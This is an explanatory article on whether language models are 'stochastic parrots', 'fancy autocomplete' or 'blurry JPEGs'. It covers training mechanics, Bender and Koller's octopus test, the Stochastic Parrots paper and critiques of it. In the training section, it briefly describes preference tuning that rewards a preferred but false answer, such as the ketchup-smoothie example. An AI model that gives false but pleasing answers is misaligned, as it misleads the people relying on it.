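# Stochastic parrots, autocomplete and blurry JPEGs: deflationary comparisons for language models

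## How a language model is trained and how it writes

A language model is a computer program that predicts text. Given the opening of a sentence, it computes how likely each possible next word is. By repeating that step, it can write an essay, answer a question or produce working software. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Since 2020, critics have compared these systems to humbler things. A much-cited 2021 paper called them "stochastic parrots". Other critics have compared them to autocomplete, the phone feature that suggests the next word of a message, or to a blurry JPEG, an image file that has lost detail to save space. Such comparisons are deflationary, meaning that they present a system as less than it appears. Some critics have also used them to argue that fear of AI is hype.

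Each comparison leans on some fact about how the models produce text, so the argument over them starts with the mechanics.

### Counting words

In *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, the engineer Claude Shannon (1948) described written English as a "stochastic process", a sequence of symbols selected at random according to a set of probabilities. Shannon wanted to send messages efficiently, and he treated their meaning as irrelevant to the engineering problem. He built a series of imitations of English to show how much of it probabilities alone could reproduce. Letters drawn with equal chances gave strings like "XFOML". Letters whose chances depended on the two letters before them gave near-words such as "GROCID" and "DEMONSTURES". He then drew whole words, each according to how often it follows the word before, and the output included "attack on an English writer that the character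 of this". Almost any four neighbouring words there could come from a real sentence, but the whole has no coherent meaning. Shannon remarked that his samples held together over roughly twice the range that the statistics covered.

Shannon later turned prediction into a game. Players guessed a hidden passage letter by letter, learning the right letter after each wrong guess. They made most of their mistakes at the beginnings of words, where many continuations are possible. In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), he estimated the redundancy of English at roughly 75%, which means that the statistics of the language determine about three quarters of what someone writes.

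Engineers now call Shannon's word-pair imitation an n-gram model, a language model that predicts a word from counts of short word sequences. Jurafsky and Martin (2026) work through an example in *Speech and Language Processing*, the standard textbook of the field, using 9,332 sentences that people typed or spoke to a restaurant-advice system in Berkeley. In that collection "i" occurs 2,533 times, and "want" comes directly after it 827 times, so the model gives "want" after "i" a probability of 827/2,533, or 0.33. "Want" occurs 927 times and "to" follows it 608 times, which gives 0.66. A quarter of the sentences begin with "i". The model therefore gives the opening "i want to" a probability of 0.25 × 0.33 × 0.66, or about 0.05, which is roughly one sentence in twenty.

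In the same counts, "to" never follows "lunch", so the model treats "lunch to go" as impossible unless somebody adjusts the figures. It also predicts "to" from "want" alone, without using any earlier words in the sentence. Counting longer sequences helps a little, and researchers have indexed collections of five trillion tokens to do so, but people keep writing sentences that nobody has written before. Jurafsky and Martin point out that even the entire web is too small to give good estimates of which word follows an opening such as "The water of Walden Pond is so beautifully".

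### Computing the next token

A modern language model is a neural network rather than a table of counts. The network is a large arrangement of simple arithmetic steps, and its behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called parameters. One version of Llama 3.1, an open model, has 405 billion parameters. The network works on tokens, which are words or parts of words. Most English tokens are whole words, but a twelve-word German title by Einstein takes 27 tokens.

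The network turns each token into a list of numbers, passes these lists through many layers of arithmetic, and produces a score for every token in its vocabulary. It then converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Words that appear in similar contexts get similar lists, so the model can give a sensible probability to "difficult" in a phrase where its training text only had "hard", which a table of counts cannot do. The calculation also uses all the preceding text, up to a limit that has become very large. The limit for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, is 1,050,000 tokens, according to the forum announcement *Introducing GPT-6-Astra*.

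Next-token prediction means computing a probability for every possible next token, given the text so far. To generate text, a program must then pick one of those tokens. Suppose the text so far is "So long and thanks for" and, for simplicity, the vocabulary has only four words. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. The program draws a random number between 0 and 1 and picks "all" if the number is below 0.44, "the" if it is between 0.44 and 0.77, and so on. If it picks "all", the network runs again on "So long and thanks for all", and "the" now has a probability of 0.77. The loop continues until the program picks a special token that marks the end. The program never goes back to change a token, so any mistake stays in the text that the model uses to compute later probabilities.

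A model answers questions the same way. After "Who wrote The Origin of Species?" a good model gives "Charles" a high probability, and once "Charles" has been added, it gives "Darwin" a high probability.

Whoever runs the model decides how random its output is, so the "stochastic" part of "stochastic parrot" is, in this sense, adjustable. Always taking the most probable token makes the text dull and repetitive. Drawing strictly by the probabilities lets in odd tokens, because each one is unlikely but there are so many that one is chosen fairly often. The usual compromise is a setting called temperature, which an earlier draft of the textbook describes in its chapter *Large Language Models*. The program divides every score by the temperature before turning the scores into probabilities. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of "all" rises from 0.44 to 0.59, and at 0.1 it reaches 0.95. At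 10, the four words have nearly equal probabilities, between 0.23 and 0.27. As the temperature approaches zero, the randomness disappears, and the same prompt always yields the same text.

### The training loss

The parameters start out useless, and training sets them. The procedure resembles Shannon's guessing game. The software takes a passage from the training text, has the model compute probabilities for the next token, and compares them with the token that really comes next. The measure of error, called the loss, is

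loss = −log p(true next token)

where p is the probability that the model gave to that token. If the passage continues with "all", which had 0.44, the loss is −log 0.44, or 0.82 with natural logarithms. Had it continued with "that", at 0.08, the loss would have been 2.53. A model that gave the right token a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero, and as the probability shrinks towards zero the loss grows without limit, so confident mistakes cost the most. (With logarithms to base 2 the same figure counts the bits needed to store the token, which is where the comparison with compressed images gets its footing.)

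The software then works backwards through the network to find, for each parameter, which small change would have lowered the loss, and makes that change. If the adjustments raise "all" from 0.44 to 0.60, the loss on that token falls from 0.82 to 0.51. In practice, the software averages the loss over many tokens before each adjustment. It also discards the model's own guesses, so the model predicts from the true text at every position. The model continues from its own output only later, when it writes for a user.

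The formula contains no rules of grammar or facts about the world, but Jurafsky and Martin use a few unfinished sentences to show what a model can still learn. To complete "The square root of 4 is", a model needs some arithmetic, and to complete 'The author of "A Room of One's Own" is', it needs some literary history. If the training text mostly continues "The professor said that" with "he", the model will also learn to associate professors with men, because that prejudice lowers the loss in the same way a fact does.

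### The stages of training

Training on a large body of existing text in this way is pretraining, the first and by far the longest stage. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), from the Allen Institute for AI, documents a complete run and reports up to 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining. For the larger of its two models, this stage and its extensions took about 47 of the 56 days of the whole process, on up to 1,024 specialised chips. Commercial developers publish less. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 gives the amount of text only as more than 10 trillion tokens.

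Pretraining rewards a model only for assigning a high probability to the token that came next in the source. The resulting model writes fluently but is a poor assistant. In an early test, an OpenAI model was asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old and continued with "Explain the theory of gravity to a 6 year old." That is a reasonable guess at what might come next on a web page, for example in a list of exercises. Developers correct this by training the model further on instructions paired with good responses. They use the same loss but compute it only on the response.

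Developers then tune the model on human preferences to make it more helpful and to have it decline harmful requests. The model produces two responses to the same prompt, a person (or, often, another language model) marks the better one, and training makes responses like the chosen one more likely and responses like the rejected one less likely. This rewards the response marked as better, even if it is false. In one widely used collection of such pairs, someone asks whether ketchup counts as a smoothie. The chosen response claims that in the United States all processed foods in bottles are called "smoothies", and the rejected response is just "Yes."

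The last stage in the textbook's order is reinforcement learning on checkable answers. The model gets problems whose solutions a program can verify, such as how many cups of birdseed a man needs if he puts out one cup a day in December, January and February. The model writes out an attempt, the program checks whether it ends in 90, and training shifts the parameters towards the attempts that passed. Some checks cover only form, such as whether an essay contains a required keyword. Pretraining compares the model's predictions with words that somebody wrote, but this stage needs no example text to imitate, and any attempt that ends in 90 passes. Whether that takes a system beyond imitation matters a good deal to the parrot comparison.

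The order of the training stages is a convention. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes a Swiss project in which reinforcement learning on checkable answers comes before the preference stage.

These later stages don't change the writing procedure. The model still computes probabilities, and a program still draws one token at a time. But the stages do change what the probabilities mean. After pretraining, 0.44 is an estimate of how often text of this kind continues with "all". After the later stages, the probability also reflects what judges liked and what passed a check, so it no longer describes any existing body of writing. "It predicts the next word" is therefore still accurate about the procedure, but a little misleading about the probabilities.

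Reinforcement learning on checkable answers is also the main method for turning language models into reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. Users once had to elicit such working by putting worked examples in the prompt. In its documentation for GPT-5.5, OpenAI describes its reasoning models as trained through reinforcement learning to produce a long internal chain of thought before they respond. The model generates this working one token at a time, as it does any other text. Each token feeds into the computation of later ones, so the model can use a result from line three when it writes line thirty. The Olmo developers released separate models with and without this feature, while Apertus 1.5 users can turn it on for harder problems.

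### Four kinds of claim

Someone who calls a language model a parrot or an autocomplete may be making any of four claims. A mechanism claim is about how the model produces text, for example that it draws one token at a time. A competence claim is about which tasks it can do. An understanding claim is about whether it grasps what its text means, and a risk claim is about what harm it could do. People easily move from one claim to the next, but each step needs its own argument, as an older program shows.

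Joseph Weizenbaum's ELIZA, from 1966, imitated a psychotherapist. It matched patterns in what the user typed and swapped words, so a remark about "my mother" could come back as a question about "your mother". Nobody disputes this mechanism claim, but it would have been wrong to infer from it the competence claim that such a crude program could not hold anyone's attention. Jurafsky and Martin recount that people became deeply involved with ELIZA and even asked Weizenbaum to leave the room while they typed.

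Almost everyone also accepts that ELIZA understood nothing of what people told it. But the mechanism supports that claim only if the word-swapping rules contain no information about mothers or anything else in the conversation. One can check this for ELIZA by reading the rules. The same premise about a large network needs separate evidence, because nobody wrote its hundreds of billions of parameters and nobody can simply read them. Even a program that understands nothing can pose a risk. ELIZA's users confided private matters to it, and an operator who kept the transcripts could have done them real damage.

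Experts combine the four claims about present-day models just as freely. Jurafsky and Martin describe answering questions and following instructions as "all just predicting tokens", and they warn that the word "understand" implies something incorrect about the kind of agency a model has. In the same chapter they write that language models have completely revolutionised coding, and they list cyberattacks, biological weapons and existential risk among the possible harms. These views are compatible, as their account of agents shows. An agent is a model that acts by calling other programs. It runs on the same token prediction as any other language model, except that some of the tokens it can draw are actions, such as making a bank transfer.

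## The octopus and the stochastic parrot

The argument behind the phrase "stochastic parrot" appeared a year before the phrase did. By 2020, researchers and journalists often wrote that language models such as Google's BERT "understood" sentences. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and Alexander Koller, a computational linguist at Saarland University, replied in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020) that a system trained only on text has no way to learn what the text means. (NLU is short for natural language understanding.) According to *To Dissect an Octopus*, the dispute started with a blog post and a long Twitter discussion in 2018. *Climbing towards NLU* won an award at a leading conference in the field.

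### The octopus test

Bender and Koller imagine two English speakers, A and B, alone on separate islands. They send each other messages using telegraphs and an undersea cable that earlier visitors left behind. A very intelligent octopus, O, taps the cable. O knows no English and can't see the islands, but it is good at detecting statistical patterns. After listening long enough, it can accurately predict how B will answer each of A's messages. Then O gets lonely, cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place.

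Whether A notices the deception depends on what she talks about. Bender and Koller concede that O could manage small talk, because a reply only has to fit the conversation. Next, A invents a coconut catapult, sends instructions for building one and asks B for suggestions. O has never seen a coconut or a rope, but it may notice that the message resembles earlier ones about mangos and nails, to which B often replied "Cool idea, great job!" O sends the same reply, and A may well accept it. Finally, an angry bear chases A, who grabs some sticks and begs for advice on making a weapon. O doesn't know what she means. Bender and Koller write that A would discover the deception at this point if she survived the bear.

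They typed a similar plea into GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. It replied, "You're not going to get away with this!"

The octopus was Koller's idea. Bender recalled in an interview with Gwendolyn Rak of *IEEE Spectrum*, published on June 30, 2026, that her first version of the story was about a dolphin. Koller preferred an animal whose surroundings are less like ours.

A assumes that anyone who sends her English sentences wants to tell her something, so she works out a meaning for each reply and attributes it to O. Bender and Koller conclude that A makes sense of messages that don't make sense in themselves. The parrots paper later explained why people find generated text coherent in the same way.

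### From form to meaning

By "form", Bender and Koller mean anything observable about language, such as marks on a page, bytes in a file or movements of the mouth. Meaning is a relation between form and something outside language. They write it as a set of pairs:

M ⊆ E × I

Here E contains the expressions of a language, and I contains communicative intents, or what speakers want to get across. Understanding an expression means recovering the intent behind it. A word's standing meaning, which stays the same on every occasion, helps a listener do this but is rarely enough. When a photographer asks someone to "do a Napoleon", the listener has to work out that the photographer wants a hand tucked inside a coat.

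With these definitions, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Meaning is a relation between language and something outside it.
2. A language model learns only by predicting text, so its training data consist of form alone.
3. Form alone, in any quantity, doesn't contain enough information to recover the relation.
4. A language model therefore can't learn meaning.
5. People constantly have new things to say about a changing world, so a system without meaning will eventually give itself away.

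The fourth line is an understanding claim, and the fifth adds a competence claim. The competence claim separates the octopus from the Chinese room, a 1980 thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle. Searle imagined a person who knows no Chinese but answers Chinese questions convincingly by following rules in a library of books. He concluded that convincing answers don't prove understanding. Bender and Koller doubt that the answers would stay convincing. They argue that a system trained only on form would fail a sufficiently sensitive test because it can't connect its words to the world. This makes their argument easier to test than Searle's.

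Bender and Koller support their premise about form with a second thought experiment. Suppose somebody trains a model on all the well-formed Java code on GitHub, without any examples of what the programs do when they run, and then asks it to execute a program and give the output. Bender and Koller admit that this test is "patently unfair", but they regard that as the point, because the training data lacks the information needed to pass it.

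They also cite research on children. Dutch children who choose to watch German television don't learn German from it. In one experiment, infants learned to distinguish Mandarin sounds after brief sessions with a Mandarin speaker, but not after exposure to Mandarin on television or radio. They also cite tests of BERT, which did surprisingly well on questions about the reasoning behind arguments. When researchers added copies of the questions with one statement negated, BERT's score fell to chance, because it had been relying on giveaway words.

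The BERT result is good evidence about BERT and a reason not to trust test scores, but it can't show that every system trained on text will rely on the same kind of shortcut. The research on children is weaker support, because a child watching television hears a tiny fraction of the language that goes into a model, and nobody corrects the child's guess at every next word. Bender and Koller would answer that quantity is irrelevant, since O may listen for as long as it likes. They are right if text contains none of the relevant information, but quantity matters a great deal if text contains traces of it that a system could piece together from enough examples.

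### A paper about dangers

Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell introduced the stochastic parrot in March 2021 in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a paper on whether language models can be too big. Gebru and Mitchell had both worked on the ethics of AI at Google. Most of the paper concerns what large models cost and whom they might harm.

Bender and colleagues object partly to the energy used in training. They cite an estimate that one training procedure for a translation model emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, while an average person is responsible for about 5 tonnes a year. That procedure included an automated search for a better network design, so it isn't typical. The researchers who made that estimate also found that a single training run of BERT used about as much energy as a flight across America. Bender and colleagues care most about who suffers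 the environmental harm. They ask whether it is fair that people in the Maldives, which may be under water by 2100, should suffer the effects of English-language models when nobody builds comparable ones for Dhivehi, the language spoken there. They also object that expensive training shuts out researchers who can't afford it.

Size also makes it hard to know what is in the training data. The text for GPT-2 came from web pages that Reddit users had linked to, and a 2016 survey found that 67% of Reddit users in the United States were men and 64% were aged 18 to 29. Filtering can distort the data further. The developers of one large collection discarded every page containing any of about 400 "bad words", most of them about sex. This removed pornography but also reduced the influence of websites that LGBTQ people had built for themselves. "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" recommends budgeting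 for documentation from the start and collecting no more text than the budget can cover.

"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" uses the octopus argument to support its concern about misdirected research. It reports that about 26% of papers sampled from three leading conferences since 2018 cited the BERT paper. Much of that work aimed to raise scores on tests of language understanding. If models have access only to form, the paper argues, high scores show that a model can "cheat its way through" such tests, and the researchers may have learned little about how to build a machine that understands.

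The last group of dangers arises because people take fluent text seriously. A model can repeat the prejudices in its training data to readers who assume that a person wrote them. Extremists could fill a recruitment forum with invented supporters, and researchers had already shown that GPT-3 could write in the voice of a conspiracy theorist. Fluent mistakes can also do harm without malice. Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after software translated his Facebook post, "good morning" in Arabic, as "attack them" in Hebrew. The paper also covers a danger unrelated to fluency, which is that an attacker can extract personal details that a model has memorised.

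The paper does not argue that language models are harmless because they are "parrots". It treats mimicry as a source of danger, because imitation of human language misleads people. Its recommendations include thinking through possible failures before a project starts and looking into watermarks that would make generated text detectable. Its conclusion warns that applications that convincingly mimic humans bring a "risk of extreme harms".

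### What the phrase asserts

Apart from the title and a section heading, the phrase "stochastic parrot" occurs only twice in the paper. According to the well-known passage, a language model works by "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from the text used to train it. The model relies on how likely the forms are to occur together, "but without any reference to meaning: a stochastic parrot".

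The phrase's other occurrence, near the end of the paper, gets less attention. The authors discuss speech recognition, where a language model helps a program choose between possible transcriptions. They want to keep that use while reducing the harms of language models "used as stochastic parrots". Here the phrase describes using a model to generate text that nobody meant. Speech recognition doesn't use the model this way, because a speaker supplied the message.

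Just before introducing the phrase "stochastic parrot", Bender and colleagues write that generated text lacks communicative intent, any model of the world, and any model of the reader's state of mind. They say it can't have these because the training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener and the machine can't do so.

This reason fits communicative intent best. Pretraining rewards a model for predicting the next token, which doesn't require it to have anything to tell anyone. Developers of modern chatbots then train them to give helpful replies, and one might describe the result as a kind of intent. "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" anticipates a version of this objection in a footnote. It says that steering a model's output towards a topic or style isn't the same as intent, and that one way to tell them apart is to ask whether the system, or the organisation that runs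 it, is accountable for the truth of the text. By that standard, intent depends partly on who is accountable for the text, so making a model more skilled wouldn't give it intent.

The claim that there is no model of the world, by contrast, is about what goes on inside the network, and it doesn't follow from the lack of a listener. Keeping track of the pieces helps to predict the next move in a written record of a chess game, so training that rewards good predictions could produce an internal representation of the board. Researchers have since found evidence of such representations in some models. Training could also produce a model of the reader's state of mind, because information about what each speaker knows can help to predict dialogue. Experiments are needed to find out whether a given model contains such information.

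"Stitching together sequences" is also a loose description of the mechanism. It suits an n-gram model, but a neural network can write sentences in which few of the longer sequences come from the training data. Bender has since addressed part of this objection. When an interviewer suggested that the output is often new, she answered that the word "stochastic" accounts for this, because the model parrots things back in randomised form, not verbatim (Bender, Costello and colleagues, 2025, in *Unsafe AI for Education*).

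### Gebru, Mitchell and Google

The paper became news before it was published. Google objected to it in late 2020, and Gebru left the company in early December. She said she had been fired, while Google said it had accepted her resignation. Mitchell had also left by early March 2021. According to press reports cited in the 2025 interview, Google fired both women because it was alarmed by the paper's criticism. Both had also raised concerns about diversity and censorship inside the company.

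Mitchell appears in the author list as "Shmargaret Shmitchell", with "The Aether" as her affiliation. In the slides for a later talk, *On the dangers of stochastic parrots*, Bender (2022) credits three collaborators whom the paper doesn't list: Vinodkumar Prabhakaran, Mark Díaz and Ben Hutchinson.

The affair brought a conference paper an unusual amount of attention. Bender keeps a list of press coverage on her page *Stochastic Parrots*, and by the second week of March 2021 it included articles in German, Norwegian, Japanese and Marathi. Many of the English headlines are about Google and Gebru, and the paper's argument about meaning comes up mostly in passing. The phrase stayed in use after the news coverage faded, and the American Dialect Society voted "stochastic parrot" the AI-related word of the year for 2023, ahead of "ChatGPT".

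### Replies to the argument about meaning

Both papers assume that meaning connects language to something outside it and that a model can't learn that connection from text. Critics have disputed each assumption.

The cognitive scientist Steven Piantadosi and the AI researcher Felix Hill think that the definition of meaning is wrong, or at least too narrow. They think a word's meaning lies in how it relates to other words and concepts. On this view, "aunt" means what it does largely because of its relations to "sister", "parent" and "niece", and text contains plenty of evidence about those relations. This account also works well for words such as "because" and "justice", which have no object to point at.

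Christopher Manning, a computational linguist at Stanford, takes a related position. He discussed it with the journalist Elizabeth Weil for her *New York* magazine profile of Bender, and the blog post *uncle noam got it wrong in new york* (2023) reproduces his remarks. Manning called the insistence on real-world referents "a narrow position" and argued for a broader sense in which a word's meaning is a description of the contexts where it appears. When Weil asked how he defined meaning, he said he thought that was difficult.

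Bender and Koller anticipated this kind of reply. They argue that people use language to convey things to each other, and that relations between words leave this function out. They accept that models learn which words are similar in meaning, but call similarity "only a weak reflection of actual meaning". They also don't think the reply is supported by the slogan "meaning is use", often attributed to the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein. They take "use" to mean what speakers do with words in the world, not how words are distributed in a collection of text.

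A person blind from birth can know that blood is red and that orange lies between red and yellow, all from what other people have told her. It would be strange to say that she doesn't understand "red" because she can't pick out a red coat, so relations between words seem to account for a good part of the meaning. But her understanding also rests on a great deal that isn't text. She has handled coats and talked with people who were trying to tell her things, and O has done neither. The example makes partial understanding from text plausible, but it doesn't settle how much she would understand if text were all she had.

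In another reply, the philosopher Matthew Mandelkern and the linguist Tal Linzen accept that words must connect to the world, but argue that a model's words may already do so by inheriting reference from the people whose text it learned from. Human speakers do something similar. Most people who mention Claude Shannon never met him, but they still refer to him because their use of the name goes back through other speakers to people who had met him. The philosopher Hilary Putnam similarly argued that someone who can't tell an elm from a beech still talks about elms when using the word "elm". By the same reasoning, O's "coconut" could refer to coconuts, even though O couldn't recognise one.

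This weakens the octopus argument considerably, because Bender and Koller treat O's inability to pick out a coconut as a sign that it hasn't learned the word's meaning. But inheriting a word may not be enough to refer with it. An actual parrot that squawks "coconut" also got the word from people who knew what coconuts were, and few would say that it is talking about coconuts. Presumably the parrot differs from an ordinary speaker because it doesn't intend to use the word as others do. Whether a language model has anything like that intention is close to the original question. Even if the model's words refer, it might still have nothing that it wants to convey, so the claim about communicative intent still stands.

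The easiest reply to assess is that modern models don't learn from text alone. Many developers train their models on images together with text. Bender and Koller explicitly allow that a system could learn meaning from text accompanied by photographs or other evidence about the world, to the extent that the added data represent what speakers intend. They designed their own photograph example to exclude this. They imagined a model that gets large amounts of English text and unlabelled pictures, with nothing to connect the two, and then has to count the jumping dogs in a picture.

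They also discussed the objection that the code on GitHub includes unit tests, small checks that state what a program should produce for a given input. They agreed that a system could learn some of the meaning of Java from these tests if its developer equipped it to identify and interpret them. They regarded such data as partial grounding, a connection to something beyond form.

These concessions limit the argument more than its popular versions suggest. Bender and Koller use the term "language model" only for systems trained solely on text prediction. A chatbot also trained on images, people's preferences and automatic checks of its answers falls outside their definition. That doesn't show that it understands anything, since a preference rating, for example, gives it little evidence about what people mean. But a critic who applies the octopus argument to such a system has to examine what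 the additional training contributed.

In the 2025 interview, conducted in October 2024, Bender still described the training data as "literally sequences of letters", though leading chatbots could by then take images as input. She did mention images in the same answer, saying that people will overestimate whatever link between text and images a model really contains because they do so much of the interpreting themselves. This is a fair warning about human judges, but it doesn't show how much the model has learned.

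### What happened to the prediction

The replies so far concern what a model understands, but Bender and Koller also predicted what it would be unable to do, and those predictions have proved wrong. Current chatbots give sensible advice when asked for help with a bear and two sticks. Models also write and correct working software, which goes well beyond the Java example.

Bender and Koller predicted that O would fail because, to keep producing convincing replies without knowing what they meant, it "would need to memorize infinitely many stimulus-response pairs", which is impossible. But a system can also learn general patterns that let it handle messages it has never seen, as O does in their story when it treats coconuts like mangos. They expected this sort of generalisation to run out quickly, and in large models it went much further than that.

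The story's setting also makes the octopus's task harder than a model's. O overhears two castaways, who have probably never discussed how to fight off a bear. A model's training text includes survival guides, accident reports and arguments about how strong different kinds of wood are. A model can draw on descriptions of situations it has never been in, as a person can after reading about them.

None of this forces Bender and Koller to give up their conclusion about meaning. They considered a similar possibility in 2020, when some researchers were building translation software from separate collections of text in two languages, with no translated examples. If such software became as accurate as the ordinary kind, Bender and Koller wrote, it would seem to contradict their conclusion. They then suggested that accurate translation might not require understanding. They could say the same about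 the bear, programming and any other task that a model learns to do. That would protect their claim about understanding, but if success at a task never counts as evidence of understanding, a lack of understanding is no longer a reason to expect failure.

### "So r u"

The best-known retort to the parrots paper came from Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who tweeted "I am a stochastic parrot and so r u". The tweet may have been a joke, but there is a serious argument behind it. People also produce sentences one word at a time, without much insight into where the words come from. If they can do this and still understand what they are saying, then producing words this way doesn't by itself show that a machine lacks understanding.

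Bender told editors in an interview that the tweet partly prompted her paper on dehumanisation. In her view, Altman was "minimizing what it is to be human" to make bigger claims for his systems. She has kept returning to the subject. Her slides for a February 2026 lecture, *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of "AI"* (Bender, 2026), list the "computational metaphor" first among the ways AI research and sales dehumanise people.

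That objection concerns Altman's motives and the effect of such talk, and it would apply even if the comparison were accurate. Bender also has an answer to the comparison itself. One of the interviewers mentioned a philosophy professor who had joked that he, too, thinks one word after the next. Bender replied that people who know a language always experience form and meaning together, so they find it hard to notice the difference, while a language model has only the form. Her reply depends on the octopus argument, and anyone who rejects that argument will reject the reply as well. Still, the word-by-word procedure is not enough to support Altman's slogan, because two systems can both produce one word at a time and differ in nearly everything else, including whether they have anything to communicate.

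### Bender's later account of the phrase

Bender has some regrets about the wording. The paper used the noun "parrot", with a picture of the bird in its title, but she told her interviewers that the verb "to parrot", meaning to repeat something without understanding it, is a better source for the metaphor. The verb leaves aside real parrots, which she thinks "undoubtedly have inner lives of some kind". She also acknowledged that many people don't know what "stochastic" means.

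She rejects the idea that the phrase insults language models. It implies that a model has no inner life, which she considers simply a description. She thinks it becomes an insult when people apply it to each other, and she blames that use on people so invested in AI that they took offence on its behalf and then applied the phrase to others.

Bender's account of the paper's origins helps explain why the phrase takes up so little of it. In late 2020, she recalled, most language models were components of larger systems, such as transcription and translation software. She and her co-authors felt they were "on thin ice" when they wrote about the dangers of generated text, because they doubted many people would want it. She now says they failed to foresee people's enthusiasm for it, and also left out the use of writers' and artists' work without permission and the poor treatment of the workers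 who label training data.

She hasn't softened the claim itself. In the interview, she objected to the word "hallucination" for a chatbot's false statements, partly because it suggests that the system usually gets things right. In her view, a model only produces a likely next word, and if the result is true, "that's by chance". The Student Life's *Emily Bender on AI as a 'stochastic parrot'* reports that she made the same point in a lecture at Harvey Mudd College, where she compared asking a chatbot a question to consulting a Magic 8 Ball, a toy that gives random answers.

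"By chance" is defensible if it means that pretraining rewards likely text whether or not it is true, but it is wrong as a description of how often chatbots are right. A Magic 8 Ball has the same range of answers for every question, while a model's answer depends on what the user asks. Reinforcement learning on checkable answers also makes correct ones more likely.

Some other sceptics have moved away from the parrot, but Bender still defends it. In the *IEEE Spectrum* interview, she grouped it with the octopus and with "synthetic text-extruding machines", another of her names for chatbots. She said all three were attempts to give people who don't build language technology for a living a vivid picture of what these systems do.

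## Fancy autocomplete

People who call a language model "fancy autocomplete" mean that it does what a phone does when it suggests the next word of a message, only on a larger scale. Variants include "glorified autocomplete", "spicy autocomplete" and "autocomplete on steroids". Unlike "stochastic parrot", the phrase did not come from a particular paper. Its first use is hard to date, partly because it was once close to a plain description, since people used GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-3 in 2020 by typing the start of a text and reading what the model added.

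People kept using the phrase after they stopped using the models that way. In The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* (2026), the journalist Kelsey Piper lists "spicy autocomplete" and "word guessing program" among the descriptions of AI that her readers may have heard. She mainly criticizes Tyler Austin Harper, who wrote in *The Atlantic* in June 2025 that models produce text by "making statistically informed guesses about which lexical item is likely to follow another". In the personal newsletter *not just anything*, ashterhaider describes often running into the phrase "fancy autocomplete", used to imply that everyone can relax because the machine isn't thinking.

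"Fancy autocomplete" is a nearly accurate description of how language models work. People dispute the idea that usually comes with it, that a system working this way must be bad at anything that takes thought.

### The prompts of 2020

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus supplied much of the early evidence for that idea. In January 2020 he gave GPT-2 the openings of simple stories to complete. In one, someone put two trophies on a table and then added another, and GPT-2 gave the total as five. In another, the speaker had grown up on the Greek island of Mykonos, and GPT-2 gave Creole as the speaker's fluent language.

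GPT-3 followed within months, and Marcus tested it with Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University. OpenAI kept putting off their requests for access, so a colleague ran the prompts for them, and they could try fewer than they wanted. Marcus and Davis printed six failures in *GPT-3, Bloviator* (2020). One prompt describes somebody who pours a glass of cranberry juice, absent-mindedly adds a teaspoon of grape juice, can't smell the mixture because of a cold, and drinks it. GPT-3 continued, "You are now dead." In another, a lawyer has stained suit trousers and a clean, stylish bathing suit, and GPT-3 had the lawyer wear the bathing suit to court. A third prompt asked where someone's clothes were after a trip to the dry cleaner's, and GPT-3 answered, "I have a lot of clothes."

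Marcus and Davis attribute the failure to the way the model works, which they describe as "something like a massive act of cutting and pasting" that produces variations on familiar text without using the concepts behind it. On their account, GPT-3 predicted the juice drinker's death because sentences about death often follow sentences such as "You are very thirsty. So you drink it." An intelligent reader would have worked out whether the two juices are dangerous together.

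Marcus and Davis also knew that GPT-3 could answer correctly if the question was worded differently. When the same story appeared in a multiple-choice question about dangerous mixtures, GPT-3 correctly chose "safe". An optimist would conclude that it had the knowledge all along. Marcus and Davis reply that nobody can rely on the answer, because nobody can tell in advance which wording will work. That objection holds even if they are wrong about the cutting and pasting.

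Two years later, the blogger Scott Alexander ran the prompts again on a newer version of GPT-3. He reports in Astral Codex Ten's *My Bet* (2022) that it got between five and seven of nine prompts that GPT-2 had failed, depending on how strictly one marks. He gave it four and a half out of six on the GPT-3 set. The juice drinker now took a sip to find out whether the grape juice had ruined the taste, and the clothes were at the dry cleaner's. The lawyer still wore the bathing suit, but the model added that this would normally be inappropriate and suggested an apology to the court. (The bet in the title was about image generators.)

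Alexander defended some of the remaining mistakes. GPT-3 completed "I grew up in Trenton. I speak fluent" with "Spanish". Trenton is in New Jersey, so this is the wrong answer to a logic puzzle, but it is quite a good prediction because Americans rarely tell each other that they speak fluent English. When Alexander rewrote the sentence to be about a Trenton native's first language, the model gave "English".

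The rerun was informal. Alexander marked the answers himself, and Marcus's prompts were already public. Alexander also tried similar examples to check that OpenAI hadn't added the published ones by hand. Still, both models wrote one token at a time, so next-token prediction can't explain why the older model failed those prompts. Alexander didn't think he had refuted Marcus. He pointed out that an improved ELIZA might stop repeating its hello mid-conversation and still have no real intelligence. But a critic who argues this way needs better evidence than mistakes that the next model doesn't make.

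AGI Friday's *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* (2026) has a newer puzzle of the same kind. If you cut a cube in half, how many faces does each half have? An old Llama model answered three, half of the cube's six. Current models correctly answer six, since a straight cut across the middle leaves two six-sided boxes.

### What the comparison gets right

Piper's essay shows what real autocomplete does. She installed the pretrained version of GPT-2, without any later training, and typed "who was the president in 1880". The model continued this as part of a longer sentence, adding "and the first president ever to resign under fire in his final year". When she asked for the answer in iambic pentameter, it produced a passage about the letters of a Mrs Taylor.

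Piper concludes that ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini aren't simply next-token predictors, because their developers also train them to follow instructions and to give answers that people approve of. She credits this later training with almost all of their intelligent behaviour. Her experiment can't show that, because GPT-2 lacks this training but is also far smaller and older than the chatbots, as she partly concedes. A large model can also answer questions straight after pretraining if the prompt contains a few worked examples.

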